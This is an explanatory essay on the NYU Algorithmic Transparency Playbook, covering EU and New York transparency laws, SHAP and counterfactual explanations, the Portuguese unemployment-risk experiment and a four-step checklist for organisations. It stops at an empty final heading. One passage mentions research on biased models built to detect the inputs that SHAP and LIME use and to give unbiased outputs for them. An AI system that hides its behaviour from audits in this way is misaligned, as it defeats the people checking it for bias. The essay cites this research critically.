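# The Algorithmic Transparency Playbook of Julia Stoyanovich, Andrew Bell and Oded Nov

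## The laws behind the Playbook and the work they left to engineers

The Algorithmic Transparency Playbook is a free guide, with an accompanying course, for organisations whose software makes or supports decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a place on a retraining scheme. Its central rule is to settle who needs to understand a system, and why, before choosing a technical way of explaining it. Three researchers at New York University developed it because they thought lawmakers were demanding transparent algorithms without working out how anyone would build them.

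The three are Andrew Bell, Oded Nov and Julia Stoyanovich, of the university's Tandon School of Engineering. Bell led the research and the writing. From 2018 to 2020 he worked at a Portuguese business school, in partnership with the national employment agency, on a system that predicts who will stay unemployed for a year or more. The group has used that system as its main example. Stoyanovich led the supervision, and Nov helped with the concept and the method.

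Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich first made their argument in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, a preprint from June 2022. They published a revised version under the same title in the journal *Data & Policy* in 2023. The Playbook came out in April 2023, along with a course at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. Studies of workshops where the researchers taught the material followed in 2024 and 2025. The 2023 article describes the laws behind the Playbook, but some were only drafts then, so its account needs checking against what courts and legislatures have done since.

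### The terms, applied to a loan

A bank that runs every loan application through a scoring program is using an automated decision system (ADS), meaning any system that processes data to make or support decisions about people. The program counts as an ADS even if its algorithm is a points table that somebody wrote by hand, and even if a loan officer signs off on each refusal. Bell and colleagues chose the term because it is broader than "AI" and implies that the decisions affect people.

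Stoyanovich, Bell and Nov define transparency as "the degree to which a human can understand an AI system". They adapted the definition from the machine-learning writer Christoph Molnar, and they liked that it centers on a human. How transparent a program is therefore depends on who is trying to understand it. A bank's data scientist may understand the scoring formula perfectly while the applicant has no idea why she was turned down.

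An explanation is one form of transparency. A letter telling the applicant which factors lowered her score is a local explanation, because it concerns a single decision. A document describing how the program weighs income, debts and payment history for all applicants is a global explanation. The applicant probably wants the letter, while a regulator checking the bank for discrimination probably wants the document.

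Recourse is her ability to learn why the bank refused her and to contest or change the result. If the letter mentions a debt that she has already paid off, she can have the record corrected and apply again. If the letter gives her age as the reason, she can't do anything about it. Bell and colleagues use this case to show that an explanation can be accurate and still useless to the person who gets it.

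Vocabulary was part of the trouble. In the article's list of terms, policymakers write "redress" where technologists write "recourse", and both groups use "transparency" but with different meanings. Policymakers writing a statute and technologists writing a design document can therefore easily misunderstand each other.

### The complaint

By the time of the article, more than 50 nations and intergovernmental organisations had published AI strategies, action plans, policy papers or directives. A review of over 80 sets of AI ethics guidelines and soft laws found that 87% of them mentioned transparency. Bell and colleagues complain that these documents set out what to do, or what not to do, but left practitioners to figure out how. They also make a criticism that gets less attention but has held up better, which is that specific rules tended to lack any means of enforcement.

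They give three causes for the vagueness. AI covers such different things (self-driving cars, robots, statistical prediction) that it is hard to write one transparency standard for all of them. Technologists know far more about these systems than policymakers do, and the gap is even wider between technologists and the people the systems are used to judge. Finally, there is no agreement on what AI transparency should achieve, and the policy debate focuses mostly on risks.

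Their survey covers laws in the United States, the European Union and a few cities and states. They sort the laws by which part of the system each one applies to (the input data, the algorithm or the outcome) and by whether it applies to one person's case (local) or the system as a whole (global).

| | Data | Algorithm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local** | GDPR (EU): people can request a copy of their personal data | "Right to explanation" (EU): people can know how an algorithm made a decision about them | Draft AI Act (EU) and proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act (US): people have recourse |
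| **Global** | OPEN Government Data Act (US): the government publishes public data | Regulation 2019/1150 (EU): online shops and search engines disclose what determines their rankings | Local Law 144 (New York City): hiring algorithms undergo audits for biased outcomes |

The grid helps engineers because it turns a statute into a rough specification of which part of a system to explain and at what scope. Several of its cells are now out of date and need correcting.

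The survey covers the Equal Credit Opportunity Act but the grid omits it, and it is the best counterexample to the complaint. The Act requires US lenders who refuse an application to give a specific reason, even when an AI system made the decision. The reasons come from a standard list of codes, such as "U4: Too many recently opened accounts with balances." The codes leave little of the "how" open, so developers know what the system has to output, and applicants learn something they can act on. Bell and colleagues mention the codes as a possible model for other industries. But credit is one narrow field with a long history of standard forms, which rather supports their point that it is hard to standardise across fields.

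### The European right to an explanation

The paper's most prominent example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law of 2016, but the paper's account of it needs a correction. Bell and colleagues present the right to explanation as part of the regulation and quote its wording, the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached." The quotation is accurate but comes from recital 71, as the paper's footnote shows. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that introduce an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but recitals create no duties by themselves.

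The binding text is more limited. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It guarantees the person at least the right to have a human step in, to express a point of view and to contest the decision, but it does not mention an explanation. Articles 13 to 15 require the organisation in charge of the data to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long argued over whether that phrase gave people a right to an explanation of the decision made about them, and the article was correct to report the question as unresolved in 2023.

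The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), when it held that the phrase about "meaningful information" gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and cited trade secrecy when she wanted more. The court held that the right covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced, so it belongs in the algorithm and outcome columns of the grid.

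The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled on what such an explanation looks like, which makes the judgment unusually relevant to the Playbook. An expert working for the Vienna court had wanted the firm to hand over the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months on either side of hers. The Court held that neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step would be concise and intelligible enough for the person who has to use it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm with trade secrets to protect must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer sees. The Court rejected Austria's general rule against disclosure in such cases.

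The judgment is much closer to the NYU group's thinking than anything in the 2016 text. The test is whether the affected person can understand and contest the decision, and a company can disclose everything and still fail it. But an engineer looking for instructions in the judgment will read, in a passage borrowed from official guidelines, that the company "should find simple ways" to convey the reasoning. The company still has to work out what those ways are.

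### The AI Act, passed and partly postponed

When the article appeared, the EU's AI Act was a proposal that only loosely defined which systems would count as "high-risk". The Act has been in force since August 2024. Article 86 of the final text, reproduced as amended on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, includes its own right to an explanation. The right applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

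The wording matters for cases like the Portuguese one because Article 86 also covers decisions that a person, such as a job counsellor or a loan officer, makes after reading the system's output. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, reads it as relevant only where the GDPR right doesn't apply. The article's grid listed the draft Act under recourse, but Article 86 gives people the reasons for a decision without giving them any power to change it.

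The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, moved the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not move, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so people have formally had this right since August. The right looks weak in practice, because the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk and the duties on developers to document their systems for the organisations that use them. A bank could have to explain a bought-in system to a customer well before the supplier has to tell the bank how the system works.

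The official reason for the delay is the best evidence for the NYU group's complaint. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards, "which provide technical solutions" for meeting the Act's requirements, and the slow creation of national authorities to supervise them. The EU had set requirements before the means of meeting them were ready, so legislators gave everyone more time. Consumer advocates see a similar gap in the right to explanation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for guidelines that would make companies offer explanations without being asked and let people complain if they don't get a proper one.

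### New York's specific law and its empty results

New York City's Local Law 144 is specific about what employers must do. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the report and tell candidates about the tool. Bell and colleagues add that the employer must disclose which "qualifications or characteristics" the tool considers, which is local and much more personal information that the grid leaves out.

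After enforcement began in July 2023, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that had openings in the city at the time, they found 14 audits (5%) and 12 notices (4%), according to Consumer Reports' *New Research* article on the study. The students spent at most half an hour on each employer, so they may have missed a few, although the team later wrote to employers asking for corrections.

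The law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether their software is in scope, so an employer with no audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that its tool doesn't count. An outsider can't tell which, so those figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. The "null" in the title refers to this ambiguity.

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the responsible city agency's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's press release, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds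 that the agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, which is a fairly serious weakness in a disclosure law. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised improvements.

No method for designing better explanations would have fixed this, because an employer that has decided the law doesn't apply to it has no explanations to design. The three causes that Bell and colleagues list all explain why rules are vague, but New York's rule was fairly precise, and the difficulty was that employers could very easily avoid it.

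The US bill in the survey, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, would have made companies assess the systems they use and sell, including how far a consumer can "contest, correct, or appeal a decision". It lapsed without becoming law when that Congress ended in January 2023, some weeks before the journal accepted the article.

The complaint holds, though not quite as it was first stated. Europe now has a firm right to an explanation, and a court has said what does not satisfy it, but practical guidance on what does is still missing. New York lacks enforcement, and the Playbook can help much less with that.

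### Why engineers?

Bell and colleagues think technologists, meaning the researchers, designers, programmers and developers who build these systems, should fill the gap in the meantime. In the preprint, they said without qualification that practitioners should carry most of the responsibility. In the published article, they say practitioners should carry most of it "at least until meaningful, concrete legislation is passed", and should keep some of it afterwards.

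Their first argument is expertise. Technologists are the people most likely to know which transparency tools exist, and those tools change faster than any legislature can follow. There is also no objective measure of how good an explanation is. In the preprint, Bell and colleagues concluded from this that technologists are needed to tell good explanations from bad ones, but the published version omits that sentence. The conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own definition of transparency. If transparency depends on how well a particular person understands the system, then the applicant is the authority on whether her letter worked, and the engineer who wrote it may be the least likely to notice that it didn't.

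The next argument applies a principle from the economics of law, that responsibility should go to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Technologists already have the skills, and the article calls the "bare minimum" "trivially easy" for most of them. Bell and colleagues answer the familiar objection that transparent models are less accurate than opaque ones by citing a growing body of studies, including some of Bell's own, that find little or no loss. When they argue from cost, though, they compare technologists mainly with policymakers and the people affected, and not with the employer, who sets the deadlines and decides whether anyone has a week to spend on explanations. The bare minimum may also no longer be enough, since printing out a model's formula, though easy, is now insufficient in the EU.

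The remaining argument is that technologists already carry the burden. In an interview study that the article cites, practitioners said responsible AI fell to them personally, in institutions whose structures often worked against it. Bell and colleagues say practitioners would do well to keep building from the bottom up, since regulation is heading towards mandatory explanations anyway. This is sound advice for an engineer but a weak reason to leave the responsibility with engineers, because the interviews describe people doing a job that their employers had neglected.

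The GDPR puts its duties on the "controller" of the data, Article 86 of the AI Act on the "deployer" of the system, and Local Law 144 on the employer. These are nearly always organisations. An engineer may well do the work, but the organisation is responsible for it, which is a good reason for the later Playbook to address more people than engineers.

Bell and colleagues propose a way to enforce individual responsibility, modeled on the actuarial profession in Australia. Members of the actuaries' institute follow a code of conduct that combines legal requirements, minimum standards and best practice. The code forbids them to give advice in a form that the recipient could easily misuse, and it applies even to actuarial students at the University of New South Wales. Members are expected to report each other's violations. A review board hears the cases, and in severe ones the institute can expel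 a member, which Bell and colleagues liken to disbarring a lawyer. They suggest that a computing association such as the ACM or the IEEE could set up a similar certification for people who build AI. The ACM already has a code of ethics that treats violations as inconsistent with membership.

The article reports other researchers' objection that such codes push responsibility onto individuals when it should be built into every level of the system around them. The authors acknowledge this scepticism, say that actuaries still have something to teach, and move on. The objection deserves a fuller response, given the interview study they cite a page earlier. A code that tells an engineer to refuse bad work helps only if she is in a position to refuse. Expulsion is also a weaker threat to a developer than to an actuary, who needs membership to practise. Nobody needs ACM membership to build a credit-scoring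 model, and until employers or the law require an equivalent, a developer who is expelled can keep working.

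## Choosing an explanation by starting from the people who need it

In their 2023 article, Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich propose a four-part framework for deciding what explanation to build. Designers first list the stakeholders, meaning the people who build, manage, use or oversee the system and the people it helps to judge. They then write down what each group wants from transparency (its goals) and turn each goal into a question for the explanation to answer (the purpose). They choose a technical method last, although it would be easier to start with one they already know.

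The article uses the Portuguese unemployment system as an example in all four parts. The national employment agency, the IEFP, uses the system to rate people as low, medium or high risk of long-term unemployment. A job counsellor sees the rating, makes the final assessment and assigns the person to a service such as retraining or job-search classes. DSSG's *Predicting long-term unemployment in Portugal*, a project page from a data science fellowship, lists the aims as identifying high-risk people better and using the agency's resources more efficiently. Because a high rating can get a person help, she may want to contest a low one.

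### Who has a stake

The article identifies four groups in the Portuguese case: the technologists who built the system, the policymakers who reviewed it, the counsellors and the unemployed. Counsellors saw the factors behind each rating, and policymakers saw a bias audit of the whole algorithm. The unemployed got no explanation, because the developers had not considered them. Bell worked on the project, so this is partly self-criticism in hindsight. The authors plausibly think a stakeholder-first approach could have helped the team remember the unemployed. But the case only illustrates the framework and doesn't test it, because nobody used the framework to build the system.

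The omission is common. NERI (2026), an Irish economic research institute, observes that the "human" in the AI Act's rules on human oversight is largely the professional who operates the system, while the citizens it affects are mostly absent. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services*, argued for a jobseeker-centred view of these tools in the same month that the NYU group released its preprint.

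The article advises designers to consider giving some groups' needs more weight than others', and its example puts affected people ahead of managers and auditors. It also suggests grouping people who share a single need, as blind and partially sighted people may. It gives no rule for setting the weights, and because managers usually control the budget, a team in a hurry will probably favour their needs.

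### Six goals

The article sorts the reasons for wanting transparency into six goals, and every goal has to belong to some stakeholder. *Algorithmic Transparency Playbook* (Bell, Stoyanovich and Nov, 2023), the guide that followed, shows how this works in a fictionalised version of the Portuguese case, where an agency scores people from 1 to 5 and offers free help to those who score 5. The guide splits the stakeholders into five groups and gives each group goals.

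| Goal | Meaning | Who has it in the fictional case |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Checking that the system works correctly | Counsellors, managers, technical staff |
| Trust | Knowing how often the system is right, and in which cases | Jobseekers, managers, technical staff |
| Learning and support | Understanding how the system reaches a result, so as to use it well | Counsellors, managers, technical staff |
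| Recourse | Acting against a decision | Jobseekers |
| Fairness | Checking for bias against a group | Managers, compliance officers |
| Privacy | Checking that the system respects personal data | Compliance officers |

The right-hand column has some odd gaps. It lists privacy only for compliance officers, although the data is the jobseekers', and it doesn't list fairness for jobseekers. A few lines later, the guide imagines a jobseeker who wants to know what data the system uses. Bell and colleagues say designers should ideally check such a list with the people on it, and the gaps in their own list are a reason to do so.

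Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable machine learning for public policy*, also complain that much research on explanations has neglected real-world needs, but they start from the uses of explanations. The NYU article lists five of these: debugging a model, building trust so that people adopt it, deciding whether to intervene in a case, choosing a better intervention, and recourse. They overlap heavily with the six goals. A team working through the five uses would also have come across recourse, and might well have noticed the jobseekers. The framework adds fairness and privacy and requires designers to attach a person to each goal, which is a useful but modest change.

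Starting from the people who need an explanation is very different from starting from a method. A team that begins with a charting tool will produce charts and then look for someone to show them to.

### The question to answer

The article distinguishes a person's goal from the purpose of an explanation. For example, when a bank refuses an applicant a loan, her goal is recourse, and the purpose of the explanation is to answer her question, "Why did the bank turn me down?"

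Tim Miller, who studies explanation, proposed that the purpose of transparency is to answer a "why" question. Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller widened this idea in 2020 with a question bank, which sorts users' questions into ten categories. Three cover the system's input, output and performance. The others are how, why, why not, what if, "how to be that" (what would get me the other result?), "how to still be this" (what could change without altering my result?) and a category for everything else. The bank links questions to known technical methods, so a designer who has identified the question has a short list of techniques to choose from.

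In Portugal, the two main questions were why the system put a person in a particular risk category and what could lower a high-risk person's chances of staying unemployed. The developers' chosen method addresses only the first. You can't answer the second from a list of the factors behind a prediction, because it is about cause and effect in the job market.

Asking people can also reveal a question the designers hadn't thought of. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* describes experts who wanted to know why a model's prediction differed from their own intuition, and had little interest in how the model worked. Such differences were the source of frustration in Portugal too.

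### Methods come last

Engineers classify explanation methods in many ways, but the article uses only the two distinctions from its grid of laws, which are the part of the system being explained and the scope of the explanation.

Designers can explain the data with summary statistics and charts, though a chart can mislead by exaggerating. Some models come with their own explanation of the algorithm, such as a formula, a list of rules or a decision tree, which is a diagram of yes-or-no questions. A tree is readable with five branching points but not with a thousand. Designers can explain the outcome post hoc, by computing an explanation after they build the model.

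Whether an explanation should be local or global depends on the stakeholder, as it did for the loan applicant and the regulator. The bias audit for Portuguese officials was global, while the counsellors got local explanations from SHAP, the most widely used post hoc method in industry.

SHAP is short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. The players here are the input factors, and the winnings are the change in the model's prediction. The share of factor *i* is:

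$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* factors, *S* is any group of them that leaves out factor *i*, and *v(S)* is the prediction when the model is given only the factors in *S*. The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when factor *i* is added to the group. The fraction weights these changes so that the total is an average over every order in which the factors could be added.

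In an invented example, a model predicts a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment from her age and her time out of work. The predicted risk is 20% with neither factor known, 30% with only her age, 40% with only her time out of work, and 60% with both.

- If age comes first, it adds 10 points (from 20 to 30). If it comes last, it adds 20 (from 40 to 60). Its share is the average, 15 points.
- Time out of work adds 20 points if it comes first (from 20 to 40) and 30 if it comes last (from 30 to 60). Its share is 25 points.

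The shares add up to 40 points, the difference between 20% and 60%. A counsellor can quickly see that time out of work affected this prediction more than age did, and can check whether the recorded dates are right.

The division has a weakness. If the invented model gains a third factor that merely repeats her age, such as her year of birth, the prediction is still 60%, but the two age factors split the credit. Each gets about 7 points, and time out of work rises to about 27. Someone reading the list would think age mattered less than before, though the model still treats her the same way.

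Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss*, warn that overlapping factors could hide the influence of a legally protected trait in this way. Employment data can have this problem, since the candidate features they list include both age and age bands. They also note that the starting figure, 20% in the example, is an average over the whole dataset, which is hard for a counsellor to picture because it needn't match any real person.

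### What the explanations did to counsellors' decisions

The 2023 article reports that explanations made the Portuguese counsellors more confident but, surprisingly, made their decisions somewhat worse. It attributes this finding to *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020), a study of how counsellors saw and used the system. A later paper, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), reports only a small positive effect on confidence and a "negligible" one on the quality of decisions. Bell is an author of the 2020 and 2021 papers.

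The 2022 paper on confirmation bias and *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) give more detailed numbers. Neither names the country, but the 2022 paper refers readers to the 2021 paper for a fuller description of the experiment, and the 2022 paper's list of factors includes "PALOP", the Portuguese abbreviation for Portuguese-speaking African countries.

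The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres. At three of them, 79 counsellors saw the model's risk rating, its raw score and the six factors that SHAP ranked highest. At the other three, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and the score. All the counsellors could keep or replace the rating, and then reported their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

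The 2024 paper examines 5,728 cases that the model had rated high risk. The model associated college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while the counsellors tended to believe the opposite. Counsellors with SHAP were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without it when college education was not among the factors on the screen, and the gap widened by another 10.4 points, to about 14, when it was. Most of that further loss of accuracy came when counsellors overrode the rating. Wan and colleagues think the disputed factor drew the counsellors' attention away from everything else.

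The 3.5-point figure is unreliable because the researchers randomised only six centres, and ordinary differences between the two groups of three could produce it. The 10.4-point figure is more reliable, because a centre that was worse at predicting would be worse in both kinds of case. It is also compatible with the "negligible" overall effect, since a large loss in a few cases may barely change the average over all of them.

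Counsellors' confidence also depended on whether the explanation matched their views. When at least four of the six SHAP factors matched what they already considered important, seeing the explanation raised their confidence by 0.28 points on the five-point scale, relative to cases with no match. The difference was only 0.03 points relative to cases with up to two matches. Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias. An explanation that repeats what a counsellor already thinks reassures her but gives her very little evidence about whether the prediction is right.

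The Playbook adds another finding from the Portuguese counsellors, the "performance-use paradox". The counsellors said they rarely used the system's ratings and explanations, yet they preferred keeping the system to losing it. They trusted their own judgement more and liked having a "potential backup". Bell and colleagues conclude that explanations should at least support decisions that people make for themselves. A more pessimistic reading is that users can value a system that does little for their decisions, so asking them whether they like it is a poor way to find out if it works.

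These results are awkward for the framework because the project had done roughly what the framework recommends for the counsellors. It had identified the users, given them the goal of learning and support, settled on a "why" question and supplied a local explanation. Their decisions did not improve, and in some cases got much worse. The Playbook nevertheless names SHAP as one of two "strong technical choices" for its fictional counsellors. Wan and colleagues would rather train counsellors in how the algorithm works in general and where it fails, which is closer to a global explanation. The 2024 paper adds that counsellors got no feedback on whether their assessments had been right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the model.

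### What a jobseeker could do with one

If the agency had shown the invented jobseeker her SHAP factors, she would have learned that her age and her time out of work counted against her. She could correct a wrong date, but otherwise she could not act on either factor. The Playbook is inconsistent about whether such lists help people in her position. Its main text calls them "extremely useful" for recourse, but its appendix warns that SHAP can produce the loan letter that blames the applicant's age.

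A counterfactual explanation may suit her better. It describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. The EU's top court suggested in its 2025 ruling that this kind of explanation might be enough. Suppose the agency counts anything above 50% as high risk, and a completed computer course would lower the model's prediction for her from 60% to 45%. The explanation would be, "With a computer course on your record, your rating would have been medium." That answers a "how to be that" question, and she could sign up for a course.

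A careless search for counterfactuals can suggest that a person become ten years younger, and the Playbook gives the example of an applicant who learns that she needs ten times her income. Designers have to restrict the search to things a person can realistically change. Even then, the explanation describes only the model. People who take computer courses may find work sooner because they were already more employable, in which case taking a course would raise a job seeker's rating without improving her chances of finding work.

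In the Portuguese case, a jobseeker with a low rating who wants help needs a *higher* one, and the change that gets her one might be another six months without work. No sensible agency would give her that advice. It would help her more to have a way to tell a counsellor what the model has missed.

### Three objections

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. The 2023 article accepts much of her argument. Post hoc explanations are often approximations, and people can manipulate them. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated such manipulation in 2020 with biased models that detected the artificial inputs used by SHAP and a similar method, LIME, and gave unbiased outputs for those inputs. Bell and colleagues add that similar cases can get very different explanations, and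 that SHAP's standard charts suit data scientists better than anyone else.

Their reply to Rudin is that no type of model is transparent in itself. Earlier work by the group found that tree diagrams did badly at helping people identify the most important factor in a decision, and a formula with hundreds of terms is no clearer. This is true, but it answers only half of the objection. A printed formula may baffle a jobseeker, but it is the formula the system uses, and somebody else can check it for her. And if simple models are usually about as accurate as complex ones, as they believe, an agency should try a simple model first and turn to SHAP only if that fails. The Playbook lists simplification among its techniques but doesn't give it this priority.

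Another objection to consultation is that it can be for show. The authors recommend participatory design, in which stakeholders help design the system through interviews, focus groups or direct collaboration. They cite a project on shared energy accounting, where designers produced better explanations by talking to the tool's users. Fernando Delgado and colleagues warned in 2021 that it isn't enough to add a diverse group of users "and stir". A team should ask why it wants participation, what participants can actually change and who holds the power. The 2023 article endorses all of this, but the Playbook asks for participation only "when possible". A team can therefore complete every step without meeting a jobseeker, as in the Playbook's fictional case, where the stakeholders' views are made up.

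The hardest objection is that there is no agreed measure of transparency. Bell and colleagues accept this and let stakeholders judge whether a design meets their goals. That works reasonably well for a goal like recourse, where the jobseeker knows whether she managed to appeal, but badly for learning and support, because the Portuguese counsellors' confidence did not indicate how accurate they were. The experiment also shows that explanations of predictions, at least, can be tested by comparing people's decisions with and without the explanation, then waiting to see who was right.

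Evidence about affected people is thinner. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied how people perceive the human who intervenes in an algorithmic decision. That person's profile affected how able and honest they seemed, which in turn affected how fair people thought the process was. The finding suggests that a jobseeker may care as much about who reviews her case as about what the letter says, but the study measured perceptions of fairness and didn't test explanations. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, on AI explanations in public administration, notes that the wording of explanations has had less attention than other aspects of their design. For someone reading a letter about her own prospects, the wording may matter more than the choice between SHAP and a counterfactual.

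## The four-step checklist for organisations and its answers to objections

An engineer who reads the 2023 article usually can't make her company list its algorithms or stop it from buying another one, so the Playbook is also for executives, managers and regulators. Bell and colleagues built the article's framework into the Playbook's four steps: inventory, plan and design, implement, and maintain. The steps contain eight tasks, each with a deliverable that a manager can ask to see.

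### What each step produces

In step 1, the organisation produces a list of every algorithm it uses to make decisions. Bell and colleagues warn against leaving out simple systems. For example, many US schools identify pupils at risk of failing by adding up grades, absences and detentions, sometimes on paper, and this method belongs on the list. So does any software the organisation has bought.

Step 2 has four deliverables: a list of stakeholders for each system, a list of each stakeholder's goals, designs that match those goals, and a revised set of designs after the technical staff explain what is feasible. The Playbook drops the stage of the article's framework in which designers write down the question that an explanation should answer. It keeps such questions only in its notes on when each feature is useful, and *The Algorithmic Transparency Checklist*, a one-page version, leaves those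 notes out. That's a pity, because a designer can't tell from "recourse" alone whether an applicant is asking why she failed or what she should change.

In step 3, the technical team builds the features and tests them with stakeholders, so the deliverables are a working version and an improved one. Common mistakes include assuming that everyone can read a tree diagram and giving people a global explanation when they need a local one.

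Step 4 produces a process for keeping all this up to date. Predictions tend to get worse as the world diverges from the model's training data, and the explanations become less meaningful too. Bell and colleagues suggest planning the maintenance mainly with the people who build and use the system, which leaves out the people it is used to judge.

The checklist doesn't assign an owner to any deliverable. It also has no point where a company would decide whether a system is too opaque to keep.

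### Five features and a default

A transparency feature is anything that accompanies an algorithm and helps people understand it, such as a dashboard or a paper handout. The Playbook describes five of these features.

| Feature | What people see | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency label | A summary like a food label, with the factors, their weights and measures of fairness | Too general to explain one person's result |
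| Data visualisation | A chart of the data, or of facts such as the number of decisions per day | Can exaggerate or understate |
| Built-in mechanism | The model's own formula, list of rules or tree diagram | Neural networks and random forests don't have one |
| Attribute importance | The weight of each factor overall, such as 40% income, 40% credit history and 20% education for a loan | Doesn't show how a factor affected one applicant |
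| Attribute influence | The three to five factors that most affected one person's result, often from SHAP | May list things that the person can't change |

The Playbook recommends a baseline for teams that don't know where to begin. If their system affects people's lives, they should "strongly consider" a label, attribute importance and attribute influence, and tailor them to their stakeholders. Bell and colleagues also reject one-size-fits-all design. They give the example of a company that only adds a label, which probably won't meet every stakeholder's goals or satisfy laws that call for recourse.

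The baseline is better than a label alone because attribute influence covers individual cases. But it is still a standard package, and a busy team will be tempted to install it and skip the tailoring. Attribute importance also adds little, because the sample label in the Playbook already lists the factors and their weights. An applicant can't learn from any of the three features where to send an appeal.

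The Playbook warns that too much information can make a system seem more opaque, and it warns about "dark patterns", designs that mislead people. Bell and colleagues cite research in which extra information made a model seem fairer even when that information had nothing to do with fairness. Their main safeguard is to test features with stakeholders and let them judge the result. Testing should catch overload, because confused people complain. It is much less likely to catch manipulation, because people misled by a design will probably say they are happy with it.

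### An illustrative case: buying a résumé screener

In this invented example, a warehouse company buys a tool that scores résumés from 0 to 100, and its recruiters read only those that score above 60.

For step 1, the personnel department lists the tool. A depot manager then mentions a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by how far away they live, and the department lists that too.

For step 2, the company decides that applicants need recourse, recruiters need to understand the scores, and the compliance officer needs to check for bias. It wants a label on the jobs page and a short list of reasons in each rejection letter. It must next review these ideas with the technical team, but the people who built the tool all work for the vendor, so the company sends the vendor the Playbook's five questions, shortened here.

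| Question | The vendor's answer | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| What are your values around transparency? | "We are committed to responsible AI." | Nothing it can use |
| What have you built into this tool? | A list of 30 factors, ranked by importance | Enough for a basic label |
| Can you add what we require? | Reasons for individual scores, perhaps next year | No attribute influence until then |
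| What can you see that we can't? | The training data, and what the tool extracts from each résumé | No way to spot a misread résumé from its score |
| How much can we pass on to applicants? | The factors, without their ranking | A thinner label |

For step 3, the company publishes the label and tests it on some former applicants. They understand the label but want to know why their own scores were low, and the company can't tell them. The company adds a line to the rejection letter offering a second reading by a recruiter. One applicant accepts, and the recruiter finds a forklift licence in a sidebar that the tool had missed.

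For step 4, recruiters reread a random sample of low-scoring résumés every three months, and the compliance officer compares the pass rates of men and women. If the vendor retrains the model without telling anyone, the label could immediately become wrong.

On its own, the company can disclose the tool, offer the second reading and track how often recruiters disagree with the scores. If the contract allows, it can also edit one line of a test résumé, resubmit it and see whether the score changes, which gives a rough local explanation. But it can't inspect the weights, repair the software that missed the sidebar or find out when the model changes.

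It also asked too late. An organisation should ask for the reasons behind individual scores before signing, when the vendor still wants the sale, but the checklist starts with systems that the organisation already has. Bell and colleagues say that an organisation's wish for control should influence whether it buys at all, but their questions are rather undemanding, and the one about values practically invites a promotional answer. In *Transparency in Generative AI Systems*, a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, Smith and Luka (2026) give buyers a more specific list that covers prohibited uses, known failures, differences in performance between groups and outside audits. They also advise buyers to write down what they could not find out.

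### Cost and accuracy

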